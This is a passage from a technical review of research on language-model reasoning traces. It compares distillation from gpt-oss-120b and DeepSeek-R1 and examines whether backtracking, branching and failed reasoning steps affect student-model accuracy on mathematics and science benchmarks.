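Length filters can work in other settings. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a student model trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces to run code while it reasons. Leaving out traces of more than 16,000 tokens raised its HMMT25 score from 78.3% to 82.5% and hardly changed its BeyondAIME score. The student was already a reasoning model before this training, so it may have needed long examples less than a base model does.

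### How much of the difference is due to branching?

The best filter raised Qwen3-8B from 57.4% to 59.6%, while gpt-oss-120b's traces gave 62.7%. The filter closed 2.2 points of the 5.3-point gap, or about two fifths. For Qwen2.5-7B at the standard budget, the best filter closed about a third. If the filters had changed nothing except branching, these figures would be minimum estimates of branching's share of the gap, since the remaining DeepSeek-R1 traces still contain branches.

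But each time Li and colleagues removed a trace, they also removed its problem from the training set, so filtering may have changed the mix of problems too. Words like "perhaps" may be more common in geometry than in algebra, for example, or on problems that were hard for DeepSeek-R1. The measure based on extra steps is better here because it compares two solutions to the same problem, but it counts any extra step as branching. A cleaner test would collect several DeepSeek-R1 traces for each problem, then compare students trained on the traces that branch least with students trained on those that branch most.

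Lu and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, since rewriting the traces keeps the problems the same. They trained four students on DeepSeek-R1's original traces and on the rewritten ones, and tested each on seven mathematics benchmarks. With normal sampling, the rewritten traces changed average accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.9 points, and three of the four students improved. When the models always chose their most probable token, two improved and two got worse. Responses were 4% to 14% shorter in all eight comparisons. Training on traces with fewer switches thus reliably saved tokens and improved accuracy slightly, if at all. However, a much smaller model wrote the new continuations, which may have reduced their quality.

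Li and colleagues argue that students inherit branching and then get lost in it, but they don't report whether the students trained on filtered traces branched less. In Lu and colleagues' study, a 71% cut in switching words had only a small effect on the student's habits. Li and colleagues' filter, which removed a tenth of the traces, might have had even less effect. If so, the students must have improved for some other reason, such as better explanations in the remaining traces.

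Besides branching, the two teachers differ in length, repetition and phrasing. DeepSeek-R1 writes more, repeats more and uses different phrases, and any of these could affect what a student learns. Branching alone can't easily explain the result for Llama3.1-8B, which lost 21 points with DeepSeek-R1's traces, about four times as much as the other students, although all of them learned from the same text. Li and colleagues give filtering results only for two Qwen models, so it isn't known how much of Llama's loss a filter would recover. They tested only mathematics and leave open whether the results hold for programming or for agents.

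### Other comparisons of the same teachers

Three other groups have trained students on traces from both gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, or what appears to be that version of R1. *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained five base models, using these two teachers and nine others.

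| Study | Training data from each teacher | Better teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 problems | DeepSeek-R1, by 7 to 13 points |
| Shmidman and colleagues | 242,000 problems | About equal |
| Du and colleagues | 264,000 traces for 50,000 problems | gpt-oss-120b, by 10 to 18 points |
| Li and colleagues | About 500,000 problems | gpt-oss-120b, by 5 to 21 points |

Du and colleagues' result is the strongest support for Li and colleagues. On AIME 2025, the student scored 77.1% when trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces and 59.4% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's. An equal mixture gave 66.3%, close to halfway. Neither trace length nor a tight token budget is likely to explain the gap, because Du and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b's high-effort mode to make the two training sets similar in length and allowed 120,000 tokens per answer. The result confirms that gpt-oss-120b was the better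 teacher, but the study doesn't measure branching, so it can't confirm that branching was the reason.

The tie that Shmidman and colleagues found is weaker evidence because they counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, which can hide a difference in how often a student succeeds. By this standard, their Nemotron student solved 83.3% of AIME 2025 problems with either teacher.

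Yang and colleagues' result contradicts the others. Llama3.1-8B, which did badly with DeepSeek-R1's traces in Li and colleagues' study, averaged 28.1% with them in this one and 15.2% with gpt-oss-120b's. The ranking of the two teachers also reversed for Qwen2.5-7B, which also appears in both studies. DeepSeek-R1's traces gave better results in all five of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, which suggests that heavy branching doesn't always make traces worse for students.

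### Does the student have to suit the teacher?

Yang and colleagues explain their results by how well a teacher's traces fit a particular student. They argue that a good trace should contain something new, so the student should give its tokens a fairly low probability. The tokens should still be among the student's more likely choices, or the material will be too foreign to learn from. Their measure combines the two requirements:

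rank-surprisal ratio = sum of token ranks / sum of token surprisals

A token's surprisal is −log p, as in the training loss. Its rank is 1 if it was the student's most likely choice, 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on, up to a cap of 100. A token with a probability of 2% has a surprisal of 3.9. Its own ratio of rank to surprisal is about 0.8 if it ranks third and about 7.7 if it ranks thirtieth. A lower ratio indicates a better fit.

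Across the 11 teachers, this ratio predicted the ranking of students' results with an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for the teacher's own accuracy was only 0.23. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, traces from gpt-oss-20b had a ratio of 3.83 and led to a score of 42.7%, while traces from Qwen3-8B had a ratio of 2.89 and led to 52.0%. In a related result, *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned better from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a more capable model.

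Yang and colleagues' study also contains some evidence against treating exploratory words as a fault. One method they tested scored 33 traces for each problem and kept the best. The frequency of "perhaps" and "might" made up a quarter of the score, and the rest depended on length, words for checking, and words such as "therefore". All five student models did better with these traces than with randomly chosen ones, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45.7% to 51.6%. Because the score combined several criteria, the improvement can't be credited to the exploratory words themselves, but including them evidently didn't stop the method from beating random selection.

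However, fit can't easily explain Li and colleagues' results, because their student models predicted DeepSeek-R1's traces much more easily but still learned less from them. Branching, by contrast, is consistent with the two largest comparisons but not with Yang and colleagues'.

Differences in the amount of training data might explain the conflicting results. With 5,000 problems, a student may not learn an unfamiliar style well, so it does better with the teacher whose text is closer to its own. With hundreds of thousands of traces, it can learn either style and may then do better with the more direct one. This fits the order of the table, but the studies also differ in their students, tests and training settings, and no one has yet varied only the amount of data for these two teachers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests how well individual traces suit a student by giving it part of a teacher's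 correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. Applying this test just before and just after a branch could show whether branching is what makes a trace hard to learn from.

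## When do alternatives go with right answers, and when with wrong ones?

Wrong traces usually contain more changes of direction than correct ones, but difficult problems could cause both the changes and the errors. Suppose a model attempts two problems 100 times each. On the easy one it always makes 5 proposals, and it succeeds 90 times. On the hard one it always makes 40 proposals, and it succeeds 10 times. Then

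average proposals in correct traces = (90 × 5 + 10 × 40) / 100 = 8.5

average proposals in wrong traces = (10 × 5 + 90 × 40) / 100 = 36.5

The wrong traces contain over four times as many proposals, although the number of proposals doesn't affect whether the answer is right on either problem. Part of the 418% gap in switches that Wang and colleagues found on AIME 2024 may arise in the same way.

Comparing several traces of the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. A trace of 20,000 tokens also has more room for alternatives than one of 5,000, so researchers compare traces of about equal length as well. This second comparison doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, since one trace of 15,000 tokens may come from an easy problem on which the model digressed and another from a hard problem that required a long solution.

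### Short and long attempts at the same problem

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open-weight models answer each question 20 times. For each question, they compared the accuracy of the shortest trace, a random trace and the longest trace, excluding traces that hit the 32,768-token limit. The table shows averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT25.

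| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Every column covers the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the differences. Harder questions did need more tokens. Nemotron averaged 5,700 on the third of the mathematics questions that were easiest for it and 16,600 on the hardest third. Within each third, correct traces were still shorter than wrong ones, except on the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, where they were at least as long for all four models.

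Developers can use this pattern without knowing its cause. Hassid and colleagues start several attempts in parallel, stop the rest once the first three have finished, and take the most common answer among those three. For the same amount of computation, this was more accurate on the mathematics questions than a vote among attempts that had all run to the end. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten traces for each question. Training on the shortest traces gave slightly better results in mathematics, with a score of 57.9% compared with 56.0% for the longest and 56.3% for random ones. For the 7B model, short and random traces gave about the same results.

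A trace may be short simply because the model chose a good approach at the start. Hassid and colleagues examined changes of direction directly by counting occurrences of ten expressions, including "wait", "alternatively", "but" and "however". They call each occurrence a backtrack, which is a much looser definition than those described earlier. They define backtrack length as the average number of tokens per occurrence. Their results for mathematics are below.

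| Model | Backtracks, correct | Backtracks, wrong | Length, correct | Length, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 88 | 70 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 352 | 117 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 70 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 188 | 323 | 92 | 102 |

For every model, wrong traces contain more backtracks on average than right ones. For the first three models, the backtracks are also closer together, which Hassid and colleagues interpret as the models giving up on each path sooner. But these averages mix easy and hard questions. DeepSeek-R1 solved the easiest third of the questions on every attempt, and judging by its average token counts, over 90% of its wrong answers came from the hardest third. Its right and wrong traces therefore come largely from different questions.

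Hassid and colleagues then grouped the traces by length, mostly in ranges of 5,000 tokens. For the first three models, wrong mathematics traces still contained more backtracks than correct ones in nearly every range. Between 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 279 backtracks in wrong traces and 171 in correct ones. In DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, correct mathematics traces contained more backtracks in six of the seven ranges, although usually by a small margin, such as 222 against 203 between 15,000 and 20,000 tokens. Its wrong traces had more backtracks in total because they were longer. On GPQA Diamond, however, DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces contained more backtracks at every length up to 20,000 tokens.

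The same-question comparison therefore measures only length. The backtrack comparison holds length constant but not the question, so some of the remaining difference could come from question difficulty.

### Do backtracks come in bursts?

A total count doesn't show when the changes of direction happen. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied their timing in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. The same model, with its thinking mode turned off, labelled each line as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting. They used its confidence that a line was a backtrack, from 0 to 100, as a severity score.

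In one trace, the model's equation required a number to be divisible by 17, but the model found that it wasn't. It noticed that this contradicted a theorem and began looking for its mistake. Six consecutive lines scored 15, 60, 60, 70, 60 and 40. With a threshold of 50, the middle four count as backtracks. The model answered 134, but the correct answer was 110.

Two successive backtracks belong to the same burst if they start at most 500 words apart. Suppose that a trace has backtracks at these positions:

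1,000 – 1,300 – 1,700 – 4,000 – 9,000 – 9,400 words

The gaps between the six backtracks are 300, 400, 2,300, 5,000 and 400 words, so the backtracks form three bursts of three, one and two. A burst with at least two backtracks is a multi-burst. This trace has two multi-bursts, which contain five of the six backtracks. The table gives the results for AIME 2024 with thresholds from 20 to 40, where the contrast was most stable.

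| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | over 99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Multi-bursts per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Share of backtracks in multi-bursts | 70–73% | 92–93% |
| Chance of a backtrack per line, last twentieth of trace | 4–5% | 21–25% |
| Median length | 5,752 words | 14,898 words |

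Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success, while late clusters are a sign of failure. The first row shows that a backtrack isn't always a bad sign. But about 70% of the backtracks in correct traces also occur in clusters, so "isolated" doesn't describe them well.

Length can also explain much of the contrast between correct and wrong traces. Dividing the median lengths by the average numbers of multi-bursts gives roughly one multi-burst per 3,100 words in both. The first backtrack comes earlier in correct traces in absolute terms but later relative to length, at about 35% of the way through a correct trace of median length, compared with about 20% for a wrong one.

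The last twentieth of the trace is harder to explain by length, because wrong traces have more backtracks per line there. However, the model may be doing different work at that point. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, asked three open-weight models for their current answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the models could give the right answer after about a third of the steps on average, and checks and final conclusions became much more common after that. At the end of a correct trace, the model is therefore often writing up an answer it has already settled on, while a model that is about to fail may still be searching. Late backtracking could be a result of not having found the answer rather than the cause.

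Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared correct and wrong traces across 12 combinations of model and test set, using two thresholds and three burst gaps. Wrong traces had more multi-bursts on average in all 72 cases. The difference was small on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.77 multi-bursts per correct trace and 1.05 per wrong one. These averages pool traces from all the problems in a test set, so they don't control for difficulty.

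### An early exit based on bursts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also turned bursts into a rule for stopping a trace before it finishes. At 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 or 12,000 words, the rule looks only at the text so far and calculates six quantities: the number of backtracks per 1,000 words, the share of them in multi-bursts, the average and largest burst sizes, and the positions of the first severe backtrack and the first multi-burst. A logistic regression combines these into an estimated probability that the trace will end in a wrong answer:

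stop the trace if P(wrong | text so far) ≥ c

The researchers set the cutoff c using other problems. At 2,000 words, the rule also requires at least two backtracks to stop a trace, so a single early correction can't trigger it.

The table shows the accuracy of the remaining traces on AIME 2024. Without any rule, accuracy is 73.2%. The simpler rule uses only the number of backtracks per 1,000 words, and the length limit discards every longer trace.

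| Words | Traces stopped by burst rule | Accuracy, burst rule | Accuracy, simpler rule | Accuracy, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 10.0% |
| 5,000 | 64.6% | 68.2% | 71.4% | 45.7% |
| 8,000 | 42.7% | 73.9% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| 12,000 | 26.8% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 80.6% |

The burst rule's large advantage over an early length limit, which Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi emphasise, seems to come mostly from the scoring. The 10.0% equals three problems out of 30, and the corresponding 6.7% for AIME 2025 equals two. Accuracy is probably averaged over problems, with a problem counted as zero if it has no remaining traces. Almost no trace finishes within 2,000 words, so nearly every problem scores zero with a limit at that point, whereas the burst rule lets the traces it doesn't stop run to the end.

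It is fairer to compare the burst rule with having no rule. At 2,000 words, the burst rule stops about a fifth of the traces and leaves accuracy almost unchanged, as would be expected from stopping a fifth at random. At 5,000 words it lowers accuracy. It clearly helps only at 12,000 words, where the simpler rule and the length limit do about as well. Under this scoring, a rule can't gain by discarding hard problems entirely, so the gain at 12,000 words has to come from identifying the worse traces within a problem. Backtracking late in a trace does help identify them, but grouping it into bursts adds little in practice.

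### Repairs before and after the first answer

Two other studies suggest that it matters whether reasoning comes before or after the first candidate answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) tested eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks and found that reasoning after the first candidate answer mostly confirmed that answer and rarely changed it. Training on traces with a lot of this reflection still improved accuracy, but it did so by making the first answer right more often.

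*FoE* (2026) classified how models responded to errors. Within the first solution, 67.1% of responses were true corrections, which identified and fixed the error. In later solutions, 64.2% were what the paper calls fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals to correct, leaving about 5% as true corrections.

This may exaggerate the effect of timing. A model is likely to fix the errors it can easily recognise in its first solution, so those that remain in later solutions are harder to recognise. A model that missed an error once will often miss it again. Whatever the reason, changing course after the first answer is unlikely to help in these studies.

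### Alternatives outside mathematics

Considering alternatives is part of the task in diagnosis or detective work. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 datasets that ask for an explanation of some evidence, such as a medical diagnosis or the culprit in a mystery. For the datasets that supplied all the evidence at once, a language model divided each written trace into steps, then counted new hypotheses, expressions of uncertainty and backtracks (here meaning explicit self-corrections).

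Around the middle of the trace, all three were more common when the answer was wrong. Salimi and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces within each dataset before averaging, which controls for differences between datasets, such as medicine and detective stories, but not for differences in difficulty within a dataset. They checked samples of the labels by hand but did not systematically measure the labelling model's reliability. Backtracks were also very rare in some models; GPT-5.6-Luna had one in 684 traces.

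The models also handled their hypotheses differently in correct and wrong traces. For three of the models, Salimi and colleagues divided the number of comparisons between hypotheses by the number of possible pairs. This ratio averaged 0.62 in correct traces and 0.52 in wrong ones. Correct traces also used more of the available evidence (72% against 61%). Proposing more hypotheses tends to lower the comparison ratio, because five hypotheses form ten pairs and three form only three. Even so, the figures fit the idea that alternatives are more useful when a model compares them.

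Some wrong traces had too few alternatives. In a mystery about a stolen book, GPT-5.6-Luna accused a boy named Rusty because the thief's note was in his favourite chapter. It mentioned his uncle's earlier trick with a decoy but never seriously considered the uncle, who was the culprit. In another trace of the same mystery, the model considered who had access to the book's hiding place and got the right answer.

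A model can also revise its answers often without reaching the right one. In one task, models had to identify the group behind a cyberattack. They received evidence in four to six instalments and named a suspect after each. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, they kept the same suspect throughout. They corrected a wrong first answer in only seven episodes and replaced a right one with a wrong one in two. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never named the right group.

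### When a change of course helps

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) reports the most favourable figures for backtracking. Cui and Ye studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly, without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can read off its preferred answer after each pass. They gave the model 260 four-option questions and counted a backtrack when it favoured one option for at least three passes in a row, then another for at least three, and ended with the second.

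This happened in 32% of cases, and those cases had "34% higher accuracy" than the rest. The phrase could mean 34 percentage points or a relative increase of 34%. After a backtrack, the new answer was correct 52% of the time, so the accuracy of the other cases would be

if the difference is in points: 52 − 34 = 18%

if it is relative: 52 / 1.34 ≈ 39%

Guessing would give 25%, so the relative reading is much more likely.

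The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question. For example, when asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". Every abandoned answer reported was wrong, so either the model never abandoned a correct answer or Cui and Ye left such cases out. The comparison is also between different questions. Choosing among four given options is much easier than inventing approaches to a mathematics problem, so the result shows that changing an answer can help but is weak evidence about excessive branching.

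*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* offers stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the reasoning style on the same questions. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned from both direct solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and solutions with backtracking by DeepSeek-R1. Which style they use depends heavily on the first word. "Okay" tends to lead to backtracking, and "To" tends to lead to a direct solution.

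The effect of the opening words depended on the task. For arithmetic in an unusual number base, the models mostly reasoned directly by default, and openings such as "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. For questions about capital cities, they mostly backtracked by default and did better with a direct opening.

Two pairs of traces suggest why. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, R1-Distill-Llama-8B mishandled a carried digit in its direct solution and answered 116. In the trace that began with "Okay", it considered two methods and carried out both. It converted the numbers to base 10, where 48 + 35 = 83, and converted the sum back to base 7, getting 146. Then it added the original numbers digit by digit, an alternative method that served as a check, and got 146 again.

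Asked for the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered "Athens" in its direct trace. In the trace that began with "Okay", it first generated Athens, then raised Thessaloniki, and alternated between the two using invented facts about geography before answering Thessaloniki. The model had nothing to check its recall against, so further reasoning only gave it more chances to abandon the right answer.

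That study is mainly about coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, but its explanation for lost coverage also applies to the choice of style. Training traces usually show which path a solver took but not why, so a model learns to choose by superficial cues. The researchers showed this with a task where two chains of calculations start from the same point and only one leads to the target. Small models trained on solutions that didn't explain the choice picked a chain with high confidence whether it was right or wrong. As training went on, accuracy on single attempts rose, but coverage over many attempts fell. Adding a sentence that explained the choice prevented the fall. In models that the researchers had trained on mathematics, starting repeated attempts with different first words also recovered some of the lost coverage. Trying alternatives in separate traces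 can therefore be useful even where a single trace doesn't explore them.

Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared puzzle-solving models that backtrack within one trace with models that make several independent attempts. Backtracking did worse on CountDown, where the solver combines numbers to reach a target, but better on Sudoku. Qin and Alvarez-Melis suggest that training on fixed examples of search can lock a model into a poor strategy. Models that could backtrack gained much more from reinforcement learning than those that couldn't.

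*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) found a benefit on CountDown too, after training small models to mark the points where they should turn back. Letting the models return once to an earlier state raised accuracy more than the training alone did. The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. This study compared its method with a single attempt that always takes the most probable next token, which is easier to beat than several independent attempts.

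### What separates the two groups?

The clearest pattern is that alternatives go with right answers when the model can test them. In base-7 arithmetic, a second method can expose a mistake, and in Sudoku, a contradiction rules out an earlier choice. A model recalling a capital city has no such test. The model must also be able to carry out the test, which the smallest model in the cyberattack task evidently could not do.

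It also matters whether the model works through the alternative fully. In the successful base-7 trace, the model finished both methods, and correct explanations in AbductionBench came with more thorough comparisons.

Early repairs go with right answers more often than late ones, but timing is probably less fundamental. A model may backtrack late because it still has no answer it can confirm, and stopping it then would save tokens without making the answer right.

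Only the opening-word experiment changed how existing models reasoned on the same questions, but it changed length, checking and exploration at the same time. A test of branching alone would add or remove one abandoned alternative and leave the rest of the trace unchanged.

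## Do failed branches mislead the reasoning that follows?

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the effect of branching alone. They removed abandoned branches from unsuccessful traces, had the model continue from what was left, and found that it reached the right answer more often. They conclude that a failed branch biases later reasoning even after the model has turned back from it. If so, excessive branching causes wrong answers as well as wasting tokens. But removing a branch changes more than the model's exposure to a bad idea, so the gain could have other causes.

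### What counts as a failed step?

The study's main measure is a simple ratio:

Failed-Step Fraction = steps in abandoned attempts / all steps

Feng and colleagues counted the steps by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, turn each trace into a graph. Each graph had one node for the problem, one for each distinct step and one for the final answer. Claude coloured a node pink if it belonged to a failed attempt and blue otherwise.

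The ten-step trace on the even divisors of 360 would have 11 nodes if step 8 counts as part of step 7. The model abandoned everything it tried in steps 1 to 7, so the Failed-Step Fraction is 7/11, or 64%. The direct four-step trace has six nodes and no failures, so it scores 0.

A "failed" branch here is one that the trace abandons, whether or not the branch was wrong. Steps 2 and 3 of the divisor trace therefore count as failed even though that branch was viable. In *ARBOR*, Li and colleagues found that on the puzzle of making 24, 6.9% of abandoned branches contained the solution that the trace later gave. A trace that follows one bad idea to a wrong answer scores 0 because it abandons no branch.

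The count also depends on how Claude interprets the instruction. If it coloured steps 2 and 3 blue because they are true, the score would fall to 5/11, or 45%. Feng and colleagues report that Claude's graphs always compiled, but they don't compare its pink and blue labels with human ones.

### Failed steps and wrong answers

The study covers ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini are closed models with readable traces. The others are DeepSeek-R1, two models distilled from it, three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Each model answered 300 questions from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition problems, and the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. With 16 traces per question, each model produced 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces.

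Feng and colleagues had 16 traces per question, so they could hold the question constant. They scored each trace's correctness as 1 or 0, then subtracted the question's averages from the trace's Failed-Step Fraction and correctness, and correlated the differences. If the traces for one question average 30% failed steps and a quarter of them are correct, a correct trace with 10% failed steps is 20 points below average in failed steps and 0.75 above average in correctness. If most pairs of differences have opposite signs like this, the correlation is negative.

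Without this precaution, problem difficulty could explain much of a correlation. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) used only the results of other attempts at the same problem to predict which of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers were correct. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, this method ranked the correct one higher about 87% of the time.

With the question held constant, traces with a lower Failed-Step Fraction were more often correct in all ten models, in both mathematics and science. In most models, so were shorter traces and those with less review, meaning text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often correct, even though those with a higher Failed-Step Fraction were more often wrong. The correlations were most consistent on the harder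 mathematics questions. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models were more often correct when their traces were longer or had more review.

In mathematics, nearly all models were more accurate when the shortest path from the problem to the answer had more steps, which suggests that the problem is side branches rather than long lines of reasoning. The depth of the first failed step had little relation to accuracy, even though wrong traces tend to have bursts of backtracking near the end.

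Even within a single question, failed steps may accompany a wrong answer without causing it. A model that misreads the question may, for that reason alone, abandon six ideas and then answer wrongly.

### Picking one of 64 attempts

Feng and colleagues then used the Failed-Step Fraction to choose answers. They sampled 64 traces for each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond and kept the one with the lowest fraction. On AIME 2025, this beat a random choice by roughly 5–13%, depending on the model. It also helped every model on GPQA Diamond, and gave larger and more consistent gains than choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review. Claude drew the graphs without seeing the correct answers and was the weakest of the models on AIME, so the gains probably didn't come just from Claude solving the problems itself.

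This experiment shows that the measure predicts correctness, as the correlations had already suggested, but not that failed branches cause errors. Feng and colleagues present it as causal evidence because they intervened on the rule that selects the answer. However, changing that rule leaves all 64 traces as they were, and choosing traces with few failed branches would work just as well if those branches were only a symptom of a misread question.

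It is also unclear how useful the method is. The comparison leaves out choosing the most common answer among the 64, which takes much less computation than building 64 graphs and clearly beat selection by tree shape in Jiang and colleagues' study. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 180 HARP questions, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. They suspect that the models had seen the questions in training. A score of exactly zero might also mean that the shortest traces were broken in some way.

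### Cutting out the branch

The editing experiment does change the reasoning. It used only traces that had ended in a wrong answer on HARP, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. The procedure had four steps:

1. While drawing the graph, Claude identified where each failed branch left the successful reasoning. It also quoted the first 20 words of every step, so that a program could find the place in the text.
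2. For the first failed branch in a trace, the researchers prepared three partial traces. One kept everything up to the end of the branch, one stopped just before the branch, and one stopped there but added a short summary of the branch.
3. They did the same for the last failed branch.
4. The model that had written the trace continued each partial trace eight times, with no limit on tokens.

That makes 240 × 6 × 8 = 11,520 continuations. The table shows how many reached the right answer.

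| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The standard deviations are all below 2 points, so these gains are too large to be sampling noise. There was no token budget, so the branch can't have lowered accuracy by using it up. Feng and colleagues infer that the models can't fully "unsee" their mistakes.

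### Why removal might help anyway

The choice of traces exaggerates the harm. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of success just before a branch. Half of all failed branches mislead it and lower the chance to 30%. The other half rule out a tempting mistake and raise it to 70%. On average, failed branches then make no difference. But of the traces that end wrong, 70% contain a misleading branch, because those fail more often:

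accuracy with the branch kept = 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%

accuracy with the branch removed = 50%

Removing the branch therefore gains 8 points, about as much as in the experiment, even though the average branch is harmless. Most of the branches that helped are in traces that ended correctly, which the researchers didn't edit.

Removing the failed branch also returns the model to an earlier point, where it can choose an approach again. If the branch is kept, the partial trace ends in a dead end, which the model must first recognise and leave. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 picks a good approach 30% of the time from the point before the branch. If it leaves the dead end 70% of the time, and then chooses as well as it would have before, its accuracy is 0.7 × 30%, or 21%. These invented rates almost reproduce the first row of the table without assuming that the failed branch still biases the model after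 it leaves.

Other studies confirm that restarting from an earlier point often helps. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) went back to the last valid step before a trace went wrong and sampled new continuations. In some cases at least one continuation reached the right answer, but other failures persisted. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) had models continue from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a wrong response, to measure how accuracy declines as more of the response is kept. Feng and colleagues' edit also shortens a wrong response, so cutting it at any point should produce some of their gain.

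The table offers a hint that the harm may not last. The partial trace that stops before the last failed branch still contains any earlier failed branches. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded from there 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.9% immediately after the first failed branch. For gpt-oss-120b, the two figures are nearly equal, at 27.3% and 28.1%. If failed branches left a permanent bias, one would expect accuracy to keep falling as they accumulated. However, useful work between the two branches may have made up for the bias.

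### What the summaries add

The summaries help to separate these explanations. A model given a summary continues from the same earlier point as one given nothing, so the two differ only in whether the failed idea is mentioned. A model that learned from its failures would do better with the summary, because it could avoid the dead end.

Replacing a failed branch with a summary never worked better than removing it completely. DeepSeek-R1 scored just over one point lower with summaries than with removal, which is within the margin of error. The failed idea itself seems to have neither helped nor misled the model, so most of the gain from removal must come from deleting the branch's full text or from escaping the dead end. However, gpt-oss-120b scored almost 7 points lower with a summary of the first failed branch, losing most of the gain from removal. This is the best evidence in the study that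 a failed idea can mislead a model. With a summary of the last failed branch, it scored only about 2 points lower.

A cleaner experiment would use branch points from all traces, including those that ended correctly, to avoid the bias of selecting failures. At each point, the model would write a branch and explicitly reject it, so that it was no longer in a dead end. Researchers would then compare its accuracy with and without the branch. A third version, with neutral text of the same length, would test whether the branch's content matters. The abstract of *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML describes the same two interventions, selection and editing, but no such control.

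### Restarts and wrong drafts

Later work has run parts of this experiment. Bulut compared continuing a trace with starting again with the same total number of tokens. For example, if a model had written 4,096 tokens and could write 1,024 more, the fresh attempt got 5,120. The main comparison used Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model, on MATH problems. In all nine cases where the token totals matched exactly, continuing scored higher, by a median of 31 percentage points.

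This doesn't contradict the editing results, because Bulut's nine cases come from traces in which continuations from the last checkpoint usually succeeded, whereas Feng and colleagues used only failures. Bulut also kept or discarded each partial trace as a whole, so a helpful calculation could have outweighed a harmful branch. A larger token budget also often made up for starting over. In 11 of 13 cases, including these nine, fresh attempts with up to 8,192 tokens solved the problem at least three-quarters of the time.

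Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested more directly whether failed reasoning misleads the reasoning that follows. They gave 11 reasoning models a question either alone or with a wrong solution, mostly written by another model. When a solution was included, they told the model to check it before writing its own. The model starts a new solution in both conditions, so starting afresh can't explain a difference between them. The design also avoids the selection problem, because the researchers didn't choose questions based on whether the tested model's latest attempt had failed.

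Incorrect drafts lowered accuracy in mathematics by around 10–20% for most open-weight models. On difficult GPQA Diamond questions, gpt-oss-120b dropped from 58.2% to 35.7%, and Qwen3-32B from 57.6% to 34.2%. Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop. The strongest closed models lost less accuracy. On 21 problems from HMMT25, GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%.

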